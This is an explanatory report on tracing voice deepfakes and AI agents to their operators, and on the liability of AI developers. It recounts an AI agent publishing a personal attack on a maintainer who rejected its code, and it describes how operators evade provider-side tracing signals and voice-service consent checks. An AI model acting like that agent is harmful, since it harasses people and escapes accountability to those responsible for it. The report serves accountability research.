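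The researchers trained the system on English speech from 54 generators, which they grouped into 44 families of closely related software. It was over 99% accurate on new clips from those families, but accuracy fell to about 87% when it had to distinguish versions within a family. It correctly rejected only 69% of clips from 11 families absent from its training data. It rejected 2.4% of the clips from one of these, Veena, and attributed nearly all the rest to a version of Orpheus, a generator built on the same language model.

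*HISPASpoof* (2025) reports a similar mistake with Spanish speech. Classifiers often attributed clips from unseen generators to XTTS-v2, probably because one of those generators was its predecessor, XTTS-v1. Such an error can still help an investigator by pointing to related software, but it could also lead a victim to accuse the wrong company.

The classifier in *Anchoring the Unknown* (Neamtu, Mihalache and colleagues, 2026) did much better on unseen generators. The study used recordings from 140 speech generators in 51 languages, and the classifier named the right source for 99.76% of clips from known generators. With a threshold meant to catch 95% of clips from unknown generators, it mislabelled only 2% of clips from known generators as unknown. But the final test included only ten unseen generators, and the researchers left real-world recordings and deliberate evasion to future work.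 Some of the difference from Negroni and colleagues' result may come from which generators each group held back.

Detecting that a clip came from an unknown generator does not identify the generator. *Towards Zero-Shot Attribution of Synthetic Speech via Audio-Text Contrastive Retrieval* (2026) tries to do so by matching clips to written descriptions of generators, so that adding a new generator requires only a new description. The method's mean reciprocal rank on unseen generators was 58.4%. This measure gives a clip one point if the right generator ranks first, half a point if it ranks second, a third of a point if it ranks third, and so on. The share of clips identified correctly was therefore lower than 58.4% if any clip earned partial credit.

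### Adapted models and phone calls

A fraudster may also adapt a known model to a particular victim's voice. Pîrlogeanu, Stan and Cucu (2026), in *Understanding the Strengths and Weaknesses of SSL Models*, trained four speech systems further on 500 recordings of a new speaker. They measured attribution with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when attributions are missed or mistaken. The score was 0.99 when the reference collection included clips from the adapted models. When the collection held only clips from the original models, the score fell to 0.66 with one method of analysing the audio and 0.36 with another.

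Replacing the vocoder, the component that produces the final sound wave, also made attribution much less accurate. The test covered only one new speaker and four systems, and its results may not apply to the many cloning tools that imitate a voice from a short sample without changing the model's weights. Even so, an investigator who has the public version of an open-weight model may not recognise speech from a customised copy.

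The speaker's voice can mislead a classifier too. Negroni and colleagues' system averaged 61% accuracy across 38 languages other than English. The average rose to 89% when they left out four generators that the system had learned to identify from a single speaker's voice. It had apparently learned to recognise both the speaker and the software.

Fake audio is even harder to trace over a phone call. For 38 of the 44 families, the most useful traces were above 3,000 hertz, and a traditional phone line cannot carry anything above 4,000. In *The Effect of Telephony Transmission on Source Tracing of Audio Deepfakes*, Klein, Tak and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of missing frequencies and codecs separately and found that codecs caused most of the loss in tracing accuracy. Training on artificially degraded audio reduced the error rate by a relative 20.1%, which would turn a rate of 10% into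 about 8%.

Shi (2026), in *Clean Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Provenance Robustness*, found that one classifier's F1 score fell from 0.98 on clean audio to about 0.45 after heavy MP3 compression. A smaller version of Neamtu and colleagues' method lost 63 points out of 100 with another codec. Some milder settings had almost no effect, so an investigator needs to know what compression a recording has been through before deciding how far to trust the result. Shi's main test had only three or five speech systems to choose between in each run, whereas a real case could involve any of hundreds.

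Source tracing works on pictures in much the same way. Many image generators enlarge a small grid of numbers into a full picture, which can leave faint, regular patterns that a classifier can learn to recognize. Resizing and recompression can blur these patterns. Adapting a speech model changes the patterns in its output, so an add-on such as a LoRA may also change those of an image generator, though the speech results don't show by how much.

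### Could a court rely on it?

*Robust Deepfake Speech Algorithm Recognition* (2025) argues that a verdict of "real" or "fake" is often not enough in legal proceedings, since a court needs to know how an expert reached it. The results of Negroni and colleagues' system are easier to question, because an expert can show the court which stored example a clip resembled and where in the spectrogram. But the location is coarse, and a resemblance between two patches of sound won't mean much to most jurors.

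Error rates are a bigger difficulty. US federal judges consider whether an expert's method has a known error rate, but source tracing has a different one for every combination of generator, language and codec. Negroni and colleagues' system, when set to accept 95% of clips from known generator families, also accepted about 30% of clips from unseen ones. If half the clips in an investigation came from unseen families, almost a quarter of the names the system supplied would be wrong.

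Source tracing can currently suggest which company investigators should ask, but it is too unreliable to prove a disputed case by itself. Pindrop, which had analysed the fake Biden call, traced a fake of Elon Musk to ElevenLabs and told the company, which could then investigate. This account comes from Pindrop, which sells this kind of analysis.

An expert could make a stronger case by testing the narrower claim that a particular tool made the clip. *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes* (2025) describes source verification, which compares a clip with a set of reference recordings instead of choosing from a fixed list of generators. If police already suspected a tool, an expert could make new clips with it, send them through the same kind of phone call, and measure how often the comparison gave the right answer. This would give an error rate relevant to the case, but it still wouldn't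 identify the customer who used the tool.

### What voice services check

In March 2025, the American non-profit Consumer Reports published a test of voice-cloning products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concluded that four of the six failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. The researchers used existing audio of an employee. To clone the voice with ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, they only had to tick a box or make a similar statement that they had the right to do so, according to IT Brew (2025).

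Resemble AI asked for a live recording, but the testers got past this by playing recorded audio from a computer, NBC Miami reported. Descript required a spoken consent statement. NBC Miami considered this somewhat effective because a fraudster would probably need another cloning service to fake the statement. IT Brew, however, reported that the requirement was easy to bypass.

These consent checks are meant to confirm that the owner of a voice has agreed, not to identify the customer. Claburn reported in The Register that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript opened an account for anyone who supplied a name and an email address. So even Descript, which had the strictest consent check, might not have known who its customer was.

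The services may have changed their checks since then. ElevenLabs had already limited voice cloning to paying customers in early 2023, after people used its software to generate abusive speech in celebrities' voices. The company said free, anonymous accounts had made almost all the malicious content. A payment record gives investigators at least a lead.

A voice service can also hold evidence that a text chatbot's provider would not, because the customer usually uploads a sample of the voice to copy. If the Perkins had known which service to ask, and it had kept its samples, it could in principle have searched them for Benjamin's voice. That might have led to the account even without a recording of the call. But storing a large collection of people's voices is itself a privacy risk.

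### Checking customers' identities

AI companies could verify their customers' identities, as banks must. In 2025, OpenAI began asking some business customers for government-issued identification before giving them access to certain advanced models. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. A rule like that could cover some people who run open-weight models, because many of them rent computers from cloud companies to do it.

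A verified name would show who holds an account with a voice service, which a throwaway email address does not. It would also deter people who misuse voice tools on impulse and don't expect to be found.

Identity checks have serious drawbacks. A company that collects passports becomes a target for thieves. In 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers who attacked a contractor might have obtained identity photos of about 70,000 users. Some honest customers, such as a dissident who disguises their voice in a video, have good reasons to stay anonymous. Others have no documents, and the World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people lack official proof of identity.

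Criminals can use stolen documents or pay someone else to open the account, as they do with banks. Even if every hosted service required a passport, they could still download an open-source model. Five of the six generators behind the recordings that Erscoi and Kinnunen played to their listeners were open-source.

A service could reduce the burden of identity checks by requiring them only when a customer wants to copy a new voice from an uploaded recording. Someone who needed a stock voice to read an article aloud could remain anonymous. This seems proportionate, but like watermarks, it would mostly catch careless people.

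### An agent that nobody claimed

The person behind an AI agent's account may not have chosen the agent's harmful act. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent named MJ Rathbun, which used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun. According to Willison (2026), the agent responded by linking to a blog post it had written that accused him of prejudice.

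The project required a human to be involved in new contributions, and Shambaugh had set this task aside for beginners. The agent's post, about 1,100 words long, attacked him personally and tried to shame him into accepting the code. About a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side. After two days of press coverage and online argument, the agent's owner was still unknown. Shambaugh warned in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that people could now harass others on a large scale with "zero traceability".

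The operator eventually came forward anonymously. They told Shambaugh that they had set up the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, in an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. They said they had not ordered the attack or read it before the agent published it. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They left it running for six days after the post appeared and did not explain why.

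Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent acted without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. His evidence includes 59 hours of continuous activity, which would be hard for a person to keep up. But no one can verify the operator's account of their own role while the operator stays anonymous. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, treats an anonymous user with unknown intent as a distinct problem for criminal law, because guilt often depends on intent.

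"Zero traceability" is probably too strong. GitHub presumably had records of the account, and each model provider would have had a customer to bill or at least a login. Shambaugh also found clues to the operator's location, which he kept private to avoid a witch hunt. But he had no quick way to turn a public blog post into a request that one of those companies could answer.

### Planting a signal for the provider to find

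Chocron and colleagues designed a method for this. It relies on the fact that an agent sends much of what it reads to the company hosting its model. The method has four steps:

1. An authority, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, plants a distinctive signal where the agent will read it.
2. The authority notes when the agent reads it.
3. It sends the signal and a narrow time window to each participating model provider.
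4. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in that window and produces a ranked list of matches, which it can investigate itself or return to the authority.

If the agent accepts messages or calls, the authority can contact it. Otherwise, the authority has to predict where the agent will go next and, for example, plant a marked file on a computer the agent seems likely to attack.

The simplest signal is an unusual string, such as a made-up reference code, which a provider can find with an ordinary text search. In the tests, this search found every code planted in a conversation. Codes on web pages sometimes disappeared when software summarised the page before the agent saw it. A malicious operator could also remove the codes by rewording everything sent to the model.

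For such operators, the researchers use the meaning or style of the content. In a conversation, the authority might write one message in an angry tone and bring up a particular topic in another. Many other conversations contain one of these properties, but few contain the same combination at the same moment. Secretly choosing 5 properties from a list of 30 gives 142,506 possible combinations. The provider uses a classifier to look for the chosen properties and reports a session if it finds enough of them.

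The researchers tested this on 200,000 artificial conversations, on web pages that a data-gathering agent might read, and on a hacking agent trying to solve 15 security challenges. They planted five properties each time and required three matches for the conversations and four for the web pages and the hacking agent. In the table, "targeted rewriting" means the operator knew the full list of properties but not which five the authority had chosen.

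| Setting | Found, no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking agent | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewriting worked very well in conversations, the setting closest to a scam. The authority can respond by planting more properties. With nine instead of five, targeted rewriting reduced detection only from 100% to 84.7%. The rewriting also made messages about twice as long and removed more than a quarter of their names and numbers, which a scammer might need.

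An operator could instead drop every conversation that contains suspiciously many of the listed properties, but this would also drop some unmarked conversations, because ordinary people sometimes get angry or change the subject too. In one version of the test, the agent abandoned 84% of unmarked conversations. At that rate, a scammer would lose most of their income.

Wrong matches still limit how a provider can use the result. If 10,000 conversations were active in the time window, an error rate of 1.5% would wrongly flag about 150 of them. A stricter setting had an error rate of 0.2%, or about 20 wrong matches, but found only 79% of the marked conversations. A human would have to review the matches before anyone suspended an account, let alone named its owner to the police.

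The tests were also easier than real life in some ways. A small language model wrote the conversations, and the marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the marked ones easier to detect. Nobody has yet shown that the method works inside a large provider's live service.

The method also depends heavily on the provider's cooperation. Only the provider can connect a session to an account, so it must keep its logs, run the search and keep the request secret from the customer. The authority usually won't know which provider the agent uses, so it has to ask all of them, and criminals can switch to one that refuses or deletes its logs quickly. The method can't trace an operator who runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

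The authority has to plant its signal while the agent is still active, which rules out many other cases. In the Perkins case, the callers were gone before the family realised what had happened. A romance scam that lasts for months gives investigators much more time.

The method might have worked on MJ Rathbun. The agent regularly checked GitHub for comments that mentioned it and stayed online for days after the attack, so an authority could have planted a reference code in a comment. Using several providers might not have protected the operator, since only one provider had to receive the comment and find the code in its logs.

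### Identifiers for agents

Planting a signal lets most operators stay anonymous until someone has a reason to look for them. Agents could instead carry identification all the time. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes giving each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier linked to information that others could look up. An investigator could then find out whom to contact about an incident, or who could shut the system down.

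An identifier is only useful if others can't copy it. Engineers are developing an approach called Web Bot Auth, in which an agent signs its requests to websites with a private key. The website checks the signature against a public key and learns which organisation's agent is visiting. That organisation may have millions of customers, so someone would still need a record connecting the request to one of them.

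A registrar could hold the name of the operator behind each identifier and release it only under a court order, which would protect people who run agents for lawful but private reasons. Websites might still be able to track an agent from site to site, unless it used a different identifier on each one.

Fraudsters have no reason to identify their agents, so identification schemes depend on businesses turning unidentified agents away. GitHub, for example, could require an identifier before an agent submits code, but the operator could present the agent as a human user. Unidentified callers are harder to turn away, because people have to answer the phone before they can learn much about who is calling.

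Platforms where agents hire people may be a better place to start tracing. Krook describes how an agent could use sites such as Fiverr or Upwork to pay people for tasks that, unknown to them, are part of a crime. Like money mules, these workers would be easy for police to find but might not know who was behind the scheme. The user has to give the agent a payment card or a login before it can hire anyone, so the platform could check the user's identity at that point.

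## Who can be sued when the wrongdoer is missing

A victim can start a lawsuit without knowing who the wrongdoer is. US courts let plaintiffs call an unknown defendant "John Doe" and fill in the real name later. English courts hear claims against "persons unknown". In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), the High Court froze 96 bitcoins of ransom money at the exchange Bitfinex before anyone had identified the hackers who demanded it. Such lawsuits rarely get far unless a business can identify the defendant. If none can, the victim usually has to drop the case or sue somebody else, such as the company that made the AI tool.

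### Lawsuits against unnamed defendants

In a US federal court, a plaintiff normally can't demand evidence until the two sides have met to plan the case, which is impossible if one side is missing. The plaintiff therefore asks the judge for early discovery, meaning permission to demand records from businesses that may know who the defendant is. Under the test in *Kippes v. John Does*, a federal court order, the plaintiff must describe the defendant specifically enough to show that the defendant is a real person who can be sued in that court. The plaintiff must also describe their efforts so far to find the defendant. A judge can refuse if the records clearly would not reveal the defendant's name, or if the complaint would clearly fail for some other reason.

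Judges tend to keep these orders narrow. The law blog internetcases describes a case in which the plaintiff wanted information from the cryptocurrency exchanges Coinbase, Binance and Gemini. The court let the plaintiff ask for each John Doe's name, street address, phone number and email address, but not for social security numbers, transaction logs or correspondence. Without transaction logs, a fraud victim can't see where the money went next. The order may identify only a money mule, and the victim would have to go back to court to trace the money further. The exchanges also had to send affected users a copy of the demand. This is fair to innocent customers, but it also warns a guilty one.

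English courts can make a similar order, called a Norwich Pharmacal order after a 1973 case. It requires an innocent business that has become mixed up in wrongdoing to disclose what it knows about the wrongdoer.

A court can't make a company hand over records it never kept. Signal would have had very little to disclose about the person who impersonated Marco Rubio, and no company knows what someone does with a downloaded model at home. Delay can also end a case. A US federal plaintiff normally has 90 days after filing to deliver the complaint to the defendant, though judges can extend this. Most federal appeals courts refuse to let a plaintiff replace "John Doe" with a real name once the time limit for suing has passed.

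Even a company that has the right record may not supply it. *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (Techdirt, 2026) describes a lawsuit by victims of sexual images that people made with Grok. One plaintiff alleges that her stepfather used it to make more than 7,000 abuse images from a photo of her at age 11. xAI reported the matter to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children but, according to the lawsuit, sent only the original photo. The lawsuit also alleges that xAI did not respond when police asked for the generated images and the IP address, which would have helped them identify the stepfather quickly.

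### Why bigger penalties are not enough

Suppose a fraudster steals $100,000, and only 2% of such frauds end with the fraudster paying. The fraudster's expected payment is then 0.02 × $100,000, or $2,000, which leaves an average profit of $98,000.

A court could in theory make up for the low odds with a larger penalty. If *H* is the harm and *p* is the probability that the wrongdoer pays, the penalty *D* that restores full deterrence is:

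*D* = *H* / *p* = $100,000 / 0.02 = $5 million

Few fraudsters could pay that. Someone with $200,000 in assets can lose at most $200,000, however large the judgment, so at a 2% risk their expected loss can't exceed $4,000. To deter that person with financial penalties alone, courts would have to collect all $200,000 in half of all cases. Prison can deter people who have no money, but only if police find them.

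The 2% is an illustration, since nobody seems to have measured how often AI fraudsters pay. The true figure could be lower. Police in England and Wales solved only about 3% of recorded frauds, and a charge doesn't guarantee that the victim gets any money.

The same odds discourage victims from suing. A 2% chance of recovering $100,000 is worth $2,000, less than most lawyers would charge to take the case. A claim against an AI company with a known address and large assets may be worth much more, even if it is legally weaker.

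### What the tool's maker owes a stranger

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists five things a plaintiff must generally prove to win a negligence case in the United States: a duty, a breach of that duty, factual causation, a legally sufficient connection to the injury, and damages.

Duty is already a serious obstacle in a voice-clone scam. American courts readily recognise a duty not to injure strangers physically, but they are much more reluctant to recognise one when a stranger loses only money, partly because financial losses can spread to an almost unlimited number of people. The Perkins lost only money and had no contract with whoever made the voice software. A woman whose face appears in a fake nude faces a different obstacle, because negligence law compensates distress alone only in limited circumstances. She may have a better claim under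 a privacy law.

If a court accepts that there was a duty, the victim must show that the company was careless. This looks feasible against the four voice services that asked Consumer Reports' testers to do little more than tick a box, since a jury could reasonably conclude that the services should have required more.

The developer of an open-weight model can't check each user, so the victim would have to challenge the decision to release the model or the way the developer prepared it. In many states, a plaintiff can argue that a product's design is defective if a reasonable, safer alternative was available. Stability AI removed adult content from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2.0, which suggests that such an alternative was available for image models.

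Such a claim also requires the court to treat software as a product, which American judges have not always done. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of a chatbot app after a 14-year-old user's suicide. She allowed claims about defects in the app's design but not about the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will rule in the case. The claims were simpler in one respect than a deepfake victim's, because the boy had used the app himself and the alleged harm did not depend on someone else's crime.

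Developers can reply that most people use their models lawfully. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, expect them to invoke the Supreme Court's 1984 Sony ruling, which protected the sale of video recorders because they had substantial lawful uses. The ruling concerned copyright, but the argument also has some force in a negligence case. It is a good defence for the developer of a voice model that narrates audiobooks, but someone who published an add-on for making sexual images of a particular woman could hardly use it.

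### Linking the tool to the loss

The victim must then prove which tool the fraudster used. Civil courts usually require only that a fact be more likely than not, which is a lower standard than in a criminal trial. Source tracing could sometimes meet it, since in the earlier example more than three quarters of the names supplied by Negroni and colleagues' system would be right. A judge would still have to admit the evidence, and the victim would need a recording.

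A victim who proves that a fraudster used a company's tool must also prove that the company's carelessness caused the loss. This means showing that the fraud would probably have failed if the company had taken proper care. A voice service can answer that a scammer it turned away would have used a rival service or an open-weight model, and it might add that a human impostor could have done the job.

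This defence becomes more plausible as more tools become available. But if ten careless companies can each use it by pointing to the other nine, none of them is liable, even though the victim would have been safe if all ten had been careful.

### The fraudster's crime in between

Even a company that made the fraud easier can argue that the fraudster's intervening criminal act ended its own responsibility. Courts often accept this argument when the crime was hard to foresee. They are less likely to accept it if the defendant's conduct was careless because it risked that same crime. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a landlord in Washington had let security lapse despite earlier attacks in the building. The court held the landlord liable when an intruder assaulted a tenant in a hallway.

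Fraud with cloned voices is certainly foreseeable now. In March 2023, two months after the call to the Perkins, the Federal Trade Commission publicly warned that scammers were using AI in fake family emergencies. A company that has offered unrestricted voice cloning since then can't easily claim that it didn't expect such fraud.

However, foreseeability alone doesn't create a duty to strangers. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people killed with handguns, along with a survivor, sued gun makers for careless marketing and distribution. New York's highest court held that the makers owed them no such duty. It worried about almost limitless liability and about how many sales and thefts could separate a maker from the criminal. An open-weight model can pass through just as many hands. A hosted service has a weaker defense because it deals directly with the customer who makes the fake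 and can cut that customer off. It is closer to the landlord in *Kline*, except that the landlord also had a relationship with the victim.

A victim might instead accuse the company of helping the criminal. To win, the victim usually has to show much more than that the company knew some of its customers were criminals. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided illegal sales by continuing to supply dealers they knew sold to traffickers. Gun makers have special protection under federal law that AI companies lack, but the court's reasoning about what counts as aiding a crime could also help an AI developer.

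### Immunity for platforms

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. In 2026, a federal judge in California relied on it to dismiss a proposed class action against Google over "pig butchering" apps, which scammers use to steer people they have befriended into fake cryptocurrency investments. The plaintiffs argued that Google falsely advertised its app store as safe, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. The judge let them file a revised complaint.

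A site such as Civitai or Hugging Face could raise the same defence about models that its users upload. It is less clear whether a company can use it when its own model generates the harmful picture, because Section 230 does not protect anyone who is even partly responsible for creating the content. A victim can argue that the company's model drew the picture, and the company can argue that the user supplied the photo and the instructions. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that the law might not cover AI-generated content, but no appeals court seems to have settled the point.

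Courts may eventually answer this question in the cases against xAI. Women have filed a proposed class action over sexual deepfakes made with Grok, and a federal judge in California refused to pause it or transfer it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether xAI is liable.

### Dividing the bill by market share

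If the victim can't prove which tool the fraudster used, a court could in theory make all the likely toolmakers pay a share of the damages. The Supreme Court of California created this option in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell had developed a tumour after her mother took DES, a synthetic hormone, while pregnant with her. About 200 companies had made the drug to the same formula, and decades later Sindell could not tell whose pills her mother had taken. The court let her sue companies that together had supplied a substantial share of the market. Each would have to pay damages in proportion to its own market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.

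This was a reasonable solution for DES because every company's pills carried the same risk. A company with 10% of the market had probably caused about 10% of the harm, so over many cases it would pay roughly what it owed. AI tools aren't alike in this way. Suppose that three voice tools contribute to 1,000 frauds of $100,000 each:

| Tool | Market share | Frauds | Harm | Payment under *Sindell* |
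|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service with weak checks | 40% | 500 | $50 million | $40 million |
| Hosted service with strict checks | 40% | 100 | $10 million | $40 million |
| Open-weight model, developer unknown | 20% | 400 | $40 million | Nothing |

The careful service pays four times the harm it caused, while the careless one pays less than the harm it caused. Victims recover 80% of their losses because nobody can collect from the unknown developer. The incentives to prevent fraud are also weak. If the careful service prevented its last 100 frauds, victims would lose $10 million less, but its bill would fall by only $4 million.

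*Hamilton* also rejected market-share liability for handguns, since guns are not identical and their makers did not all sell them in the same way. A similar objection would probably defeat a claim against voice-cloning companies. A family like the Perkins may also be unable to prove that the caller used AI at all, whereas Sindell's mother had certainly taken DES.

A court could use each tool's share of frauds instead of its share of sales, which would be much fairer to careful companies. Researchers might estimate that share by running source tracing on a large sample of scam recordings, where mistakes about single clips matter less as long as the error rates are known. But this would need thousands of recordings, and most victims don't record the calls. Generators missing from the tracing model's training data would also distort the estimate.

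### What mock jurors did without a scammer to blame

Nguyen and colleagues tested how ordinary people divide the blame in cases like these. They recruited 199 US adults online, all with university degrees, and gave each person two of four fictional lawsuits, which produced 398 sets of answers.

In one of the lawsuits, a fan of a TikTok influencer makes several fake recordings of her pleading for help after a kidnapping. He makes one with a generative AI tool and the others with older, non-AI software, then shares them on a fan forum. An anonymous scammer plays one to the influencer's husband, who sends $100,000 without calling her. Police never find the scammer or the money and can't tell which recording the scammer used. The couple sue the fan, who knew nothing about the scam, and the company behind the AI tool.

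Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the couple, the fan, the AI company and the AI system. They then divided it again without the AI system, because it is not a legal person. Finally, the researchers explained how the percentages would translate into money and asked them to divide the fault a third time.

Participants couldn't assign fault to the scammer, so the study can't measure how much blame jurors would give a missing criminal. When the AI system was also off the list, the average answers came close to the split the researchers had designed the story to suggest, 80% for the fan and 20% for the couple. In the half of the kidnapping sample for which the paper reports this figure, 44 of 52 answers assigned no fault to the AI company. That result is discouraging for victims who can't identify the tool, but the researchers had told participants there was no evidence that the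 AI recording was the one used, a point lawyers would argue before a real jury.

Participants did have to reassign the AI system's share of the blame. About 36% of them blamed the system in at least one story, though only 15.6% of answers in the kidnapping case did so. When participants could no longer blame the system, they often did not shift its whole share to the AI company. In a different story, about a leaked manuscript, one participant first gave the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI system 15%. If the company had taken over the system's share, it would have had 55%. The participant instead gave the company 30%, the user 45% and the victim 25%. In a $100,000 case where everyone pays only their own share, that difference costs the victim $15,000, even if the user can pay.

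In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI system, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user. This figure assumes that the company should have taken all of the system's blame. Under a less demanding test, in which everyone's share should grow in proportion, the figure was 27%.

The researchers also tested whether jurors would change their findings of fault to help a victim get paid. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole award from any defendant who is even slightly at fault. After learning this rule, one participant in the kidnapping case raised the AI company's share from zero to 10% and gave no explanation. With the couple's share also at 10%, the company would have owed $90,000 instead of nothing. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold of this kind after participants learned about it, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. But participants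 did not hear witnesses or debate with other jurors, so a sympathetic jury in a real trial might behave differently.

Courts do sometimes have to decide what happens to a missing criminal's share, and the choice can matter more than the jury's view of the AI company. Suppose a jury could blame everyone and gave the scammer 80%, the company 15% and the victim 5% of a $100,000 loss:

| Who takes over the scammer's 80% | AI company pays | Victim loses |
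|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $15,000 | $85,000 |
| The company and the victim, in proportion to their fault | $75,000 | $25,000 |
| The company | $95,000 | $5,000 |

Texas law can produce the first result because it lets a defendant list an unknown criminal as "John Doe" on the verdict form, and a defendant with half the fault or less usually pays only its own share. The second follows the method that Nguyen and colleagues found in several US laws and court rulings on defendants who can't pay. The third follows a rule that the American Law Institute recommends for defendants who failed to protect someone from a specific risk of intentional harm. A victim who was partly at fault could get nothing in the few states that still bar such claims.

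### The new EU rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It applies to products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. According to its recitals, as reproduced on the legal website Lexaris, software includes both downloads and online services, and courts should treat AI system providers as manufacturers. The contents of a media file are not a product, so a victim could bring a claim over the tool that made a fake recording but not over the recording itself.

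The Directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who shares a LoRA for free is probably exempt. A company isn't exempt just because it charges nothing, since the Directive also covers free supply in the course of business. Courts may have to decide whether a company that publishes open weights mainly to attract customers to its other services is acting commercially. A business that substantially modifies another's model and then puts it on the market counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. The Directive does not cover models that were on the market before the deadline, such as the first Stable Diffusion.

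The biggest obstacle for most fraud victims is that the Directive doesn't list stolen money among the losses it compensates. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of private data. A family in the Perkins' position might recover the cost of treating a diagnosed anxiety disorder, but apparently not the money they sent. Companies such as Fideuram can't claim at all, because the Directive protects only natural persons. A teenager who develops depression after classmates circulate a fake nude of her has a better case than a fraud victim.

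She would still have to prove that the tool was defective and that the defect caused her illness. Under the Directive, once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can challenge either presumption. But it can't reduce its liability by arguing that someone else's act contributed to the harm, so if the defect were proven, it would be liable for the full damage even if the person who made the picture were never found.

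These rules help the victim against a company she has already identified, but not in finding out which of several tools made the picture, because she must sue a company before she can ask it for evidence. However, the three-year limit for suing starts only when she knows, or should know, which company is liable. That is more generous than the rule many John Doe plaintiffs face in the United States, although her right to compensation normally expires after ten years.

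Under the Directive, if a victim can't find a manufacturer, importer or other responsible business in the EU, they can ask a distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that can't do so within a month becomes liable. The same can apply to an online marketplace that gives consumers the impression that it is the seller. This could matter for nudify apps with anonymous operators, if a shop or marketplace sold them.

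If nobody is liable, or the liable businesses are insolvent, Article 8(5) allows but does not require member states to compensate victims through existing or new schemes, preferably without public money. Schemes under this article cover only damage from defective products, so they would not cover someone whom a criminal defrauded with a tool that worked properly.

Victims can still bring ordinary negligence claims under national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made evidence easier to obtain in such cases. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it was withdrawing the proposal.

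### When providing a model is a crime

Prosecutors could also act against the person who supplied the tool. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) analyses when German law would allow this for AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Two cybercrime prosecutors and two legal scholars separately applied the law to hypothetical cases, then resolved their disagreements.

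The user who makes the image is the main offender. The person responsible for the model can be guilty of aiding the offence, but only if they acted intentionally, which can include knowingly accepting the risk but does not include carelessness. Under German criminal law only an individual can be guilty, so prosecutors would have to charge a company's legal representative rather than the company. They should not need to catch the user first, provided they can prove that somebody committed the main offence.

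When several people have worked on a model, the main legal risk falls on whoever modified it last, because the original developer is further removed from the crime. With image models, the last person to modify the model is often an anonymous uploader whom investigators can't identify.

Safeguards are important evidence of what a provider intended. A provider that uses up-to-date measures to reduce the risk of abuse to a tolerable level is unlikely to be charged with aiding. For a downloadable model, the provider has to meet this standard when the user downloads it, while a hosted provider has to meet it again at every request. Merely banning abuse images in the terms of use gives no protection, and prosecutors could use the ban as evidence that the provider foresaw the risk.

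This analysis comes from experts who understand how such cases would reach court, but it is not a court ruling and concerns only one offence. A prosecutor charging a voice-model developer with aiding fraud would again have to prove intent, and a developer who released a general-purpose model with reasonable safeguards would probably have little to fear.

### Should developers pay for other people's crimes?

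xAI wants the user to pay. In July 2026 it sued Terry Harwood, whom it accuses of making child abuse images with Grok. According to Techdirt, the company argues that its terms of service oblige him to cover what it loses in lawsuits by his victims. This only works with a user whom the company can identify and who has money. If the user is missing, either the victim bears the loss or someone further up the chain does.

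One argument for making AI companies pay for harm is that it gives them an incentive to prevent it. Suppose a voice service could prevent 50 frauds a year, each costing the victim $100,000, by spending $1 million on consent checks. The checks would save victims $5 million, but a company that never pays for fraud has no financial reason to buy them. If it had to pay a quarter of those losses, the checks would save it $1.25 million, which is more than they cost.

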